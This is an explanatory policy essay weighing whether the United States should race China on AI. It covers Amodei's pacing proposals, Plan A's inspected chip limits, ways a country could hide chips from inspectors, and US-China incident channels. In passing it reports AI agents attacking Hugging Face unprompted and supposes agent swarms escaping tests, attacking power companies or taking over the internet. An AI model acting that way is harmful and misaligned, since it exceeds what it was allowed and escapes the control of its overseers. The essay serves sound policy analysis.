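Suppose restraint gives the United States a 60% chance of leading and carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, while racing raises these chances to 80% and 20%. If enmity is 0.5, restraint is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so restraint is better. If enmity is 1, racing is better, at 0.64 against 0.57. The two are equal when enmity is about 0.68.

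Losing to China is the largest risk here, but it does not override the others. Under restraint, with enmity at 0.5, a Chinese lead accounts for an expected loss of 0.19 and catastrophe for only 0.05, yet restraint is the better policy.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is. With enmity at 0.5, racing is the better choice if its chance of catastrophe is below about 16%. With enmity at 1, that threshold rises to about 29%. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing because one of them expects alignment to be easier.

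So far the sum assumes that China holds back whatever the United States does. The table adds two cases in which China races.

| United States | China | p | d | Value if e = 0.5 | Value if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Races | Races | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

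China's response to American choices can matter more than how bad a Chinese victory would be. If China will do the same thing whatever the United States does, the United States should hold back when enmity is 0.5 and race when it is 1. If China copies the United States, the United States should hold back at both levels, because a joint race leaves the American chance of leading at 60% and only adds danger. If China would race only to exploit American restraint, the United States should race at both levels.

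The sum also treats a Chinese lead as a single outcome, although it might last for decades or only a few months. Suppose lasting Chinese dominance would be as bad as a catastrophe, and a temporary lead a tenth as bad. If a lead has a 24% chance of becoming lasting, as in the earlier example with four steps, enmity is about 0.32. That is less than half the 0.68 at which racing becomes worthwhile in the first comparison. For enmity to reach 0.68, the chance that a Chinese lead would last has to be about 64%.

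The sum also treats every safe American lead as a complete success, even one that produces a dictator in Washington, and this favours racing. Leaving out the benefits of getting safe AI sooner, such as new medicines, favours restraint. The sum also compares only two policies, although a government could raise p without raising d very much, for example by protecting American models from theft.

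## Ways to limit the race without conceding it

Premise 5, that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible, holds only if no other policy does better against Chinese dominance and the other risks combined. Maximum speed has one advantage over the alternatives: the United States can pursue it without asking anything of China, and so without having to trust it. It is also close to official policy. After hosting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump said the United States would not be putting on the brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

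A president could speed up the construction of power lines and still slow down the riskiest AI training. Dropping safety rules would not be enough to reach maximum speed. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, but also found that much of the work on infrastructure, energy and government purchasing was unfinished.

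### Spending part of a lead on safety

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out an early version of this idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would scale up quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its rivals would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei proposed much the same alliance in an essay published in June 2026.

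By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but that researchers can learn much from today's models.

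He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors can agree among themselves.
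3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since started working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. Amodei still opposes a halt because he thinks it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

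The first two steps require nothing from China. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, and a lead of about eight months is too short for that if China continues at full speed. Slowing US development to half speed doesn't help, because it only uses up the same eight-month lead over 16 months. To gain more time, the United States would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down.

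Amodei wants to limit the race without conceding it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

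The main objection is that seeking a lead antagonizes the rival whose cooperation the third step needs. A freelance policy adviser, in a letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a critic of one of Amodei's earlier essays who complains that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

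China's first reaction was hostile. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes another state newspaper, the Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. State newspapers might have attacked any American plan, but Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI's risks seriously and rejects only the premise that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, the export controls are a bigger obstacle than Amodei's wording.

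One reply is that pressure and negotiation can work together, as they did when the United States deployed missiles in Europe before the INF Treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. His approach combines a threat with something for China to gain. Amodei's third step is less attractive to China because he wants to keep export controls while coordinating with Beijing. American AI development would be slower and perhaps safer, but China would get no more chips.

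Other critics doubt that a lead can do what Amodei wants. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls have slowed China but won't stop it from eventually developing its own very powerful AI. If so, the United States should use the delay to prepare an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, even as it tries to set an example on safety. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but thinks other companies copy good practices more readily from a leader.

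### A limit that both countries inspect

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. It is a story running to 2040 in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries follow their own interests, cheating when it benefits them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the plan would work.

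In the late 2020s, an American president concludes that the country can't control AI while it is racing, and proposes joint regulation to China. The two governments first take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors at those factories can check that every chip goes to a licensed buyer. The governments then locate existing chips, using sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

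AI companies in both countries keep training and selling models, but only in these data centres and only up to an agreed level of capability. The two governments raise that limit together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human minds, and use it under heavy guard to work out how to align anything stronger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a stricter proposal from November 2025, would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model, in order to stop dangerous advances until they could proceed safely.

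Plan A would require major concessions from China. American inspectors would enter its data centres and chip factories, and Chinese companies could no longer publish the weights of their best models, because the weights would have to stay in monitored data centres. That would be a real sacrifice, since about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face derive from Chinese ones, according to the Trivium podcast. The plan might also require Chinese inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories, which would be awkward for Taiwan's government, which Beijing does not recognize.

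The United States would have to give up its lead, which someone who accepts premise 1 may see as conceding half the race. The reply is that a tie also keeps China from dominating, without relying on American companies to stay ahead every year. But an equal ceiling on AI might not keep the countries equal. In Alexander's example, advanced AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the American economy would have grown nine times as much. Plan A therefore also confines the fastest growth to monitored economic zones, which would make the agreement even more intrusive.

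### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had a million advanced chips, that would leave 15,000 unlocated, about seven times as many as DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3. Those 15,000 chips would need roughly 20 megawatts of power, about as much as a large factory, so satellites might not identify them.

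The project calculates that a country hiding this share of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage, so the agreement would have to achieve its purpose before then. The estimate depends heavily on how fast the hidden team's software improves. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after just under four years 1.5% of the chips could do as much training as all of them could at the start. A hidden team working alone would progress more slowly because it would have few chips for experiments, but it could also use any methods that the legal projects published or failed to protect.

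Finding every chip may therefore matter less than keeping the best algorithms secret. If the inspectors missed 4.5% of the chips instead of 1.5%, the hidden team would reach the same point only one year earlier. If the team could copy each new algorithm from the legal projects, it might save several years.

A country might also try to train AI without specialized chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The essay concludes that even the Chinese government could not do this secretly. The largest successful training run spread across many sites has so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Training without specialized chips would become easier as algorithms and ordinary chips improved, which is another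 reason an agreement could not simply freeze AI for 50 years.

### What inspectors could count

NIPP, an American defence policy institute, objects that arms control does not suit AI. A treaty can count and cap weapons, it argues, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against trying to count "AIs", but it is less convincing against counting chips, which are one of those inputs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power, unlike data and algorithms, is physical and can be measured and withheld.

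The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons until it expired in 2026, is a useful comparison.

| | Missiles and bombers under New START | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible limit | 700 deployed on each side | Number of chips, or calculations per training run | What a model can do |
| Main checks | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Factory and sales records, inspections and cameras | Tests by people with access to the model |
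| Hardest to find | Missiles hidden away from known bases | A few thousand chips in an ordinary building | A copy on a disk |
| Value of a small hidden stock | Small next to hundreds of legal missiles | Grows as algorithms improve | As capable as the original, given chips to run it |

The last row shows the most important difference. Ten hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with hundreds each, and they would not have become more powerful by themselves. But better software can let ten thousand hidden chips do more each year with no change to the hardware.

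According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, if governments let them in. A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply came back within 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

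It is harder to check what the chips are doing without revealing trade secrets or military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would put monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate one that both countries trust. The trusted centre could repeat samples of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. With serious effort, this could be ready within a few years. AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to inspect, because no army wants its rival to examine its drones. An agreement could therefore limit the training of a superintelligence well before it could limit military AI in general.

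### Human control and an incident channel

Governments can also cooperate on a few specific dangers while they continue to compete. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this as a precedent for cooperating without ending the rivalry, and calls for a similar channel for AI. The 2024 agreement required very little of either side. It did not provide for inspections or cover the warning systems that inform launch decisions.

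The next agreement came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The Center for American Progress had hoped the two governments would use their talks that month to discuss loss of control over AI and ways to slow its development. The American account, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), announced something more limited, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's term for AI in general) and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next meeting was due by November. It was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other.

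The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The leaders also differed on substance. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* quotes Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control. Trump wanted to "leave it exactly where it is".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and that of China's state news agency, Xinhua, which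 quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, while Xinhua described a general aim that Xi proposed. Bessent did not define "major." The agreement he described could allow a drone to choose its own target but forbid an automated missile barrage, or it could allow both if an officer had approved the operation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but that report needs to be confirmed by a text from either government. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that Trump and Xi still disagreed about AI governance more broadly.

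None of these understandings is a treaty, and none includes inspections or penalties. The leaders are talking, but by early December there was no good public evidence that the incident channel was working. Their next chance to meet is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026) lists new technologies among the summit's main themes. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting.

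Such small measures don't slow the race. Both countries could honour every promise and still build AI they can't control, and leaders might use the talks as an excuse to avoid harder limits. But the measures could help prevent a crisis that starts by mistake. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese power companies, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement was worth having even though both countries went on building missiles.

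A channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Trivium podcast cites China's handling of COVID-19 to suggest that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident. American companies might also hesitate to tell a rival government how their systems had escaped.

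### Whether China would keep a bargain

NIPP argues that China gains most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. This fear has some basis in history. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but in 2018 a senior American intelligence official said that China was breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union broke a much more serious promise when it joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

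These cases are good reasons to reject a Chinese promise to slow down unless it comes with inspections. They are weaker objections to Plan A, which assumes that China will hide what it can. Stalling is harder to prevent. China could keep discussing definitions and inspection rules while its companies caught up, and if the United States slowed down during the talks, it would lose a month of its lead for every month they lasted. The United States can avoid this by keeping its export controls and continuing its own development until inspections begin.

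The best reason to expect China to agree to a tie verified by inspections is that it is behind. Suppose each country values leading at 1 and values either trailing or a catastrophe at 0. If they race, the United States has a 75% chance of leading and China 25%, and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever leads. Racing is worth 0.6 to the United States and 0.2 to China. Suppose the agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5%. China gains from it if it values a safe tie at more than about 0.21, but the United States gains only if it values one at more than about 0.63.

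With these invented figures, the leading country is harder to persuade. American voters may wonder why they should trade a probable win for a tie, and the answer depends on how dangerous they think the race is. China would also be less interested if its leaders expected to overtake the United States later through better chips and more electricity, or if they did not believe that superintelligence was close. An agreement is therefore most likely when American leaders worry about losing control and Chinese leaders worry that the United States will win.

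The United States and China could test now whether inspections would work. Each could invite the other to count the chips in one commercial data centre, without limiting what the chips are used for. This would give away very little, and if China refused, the United States would have lost none of its lead.
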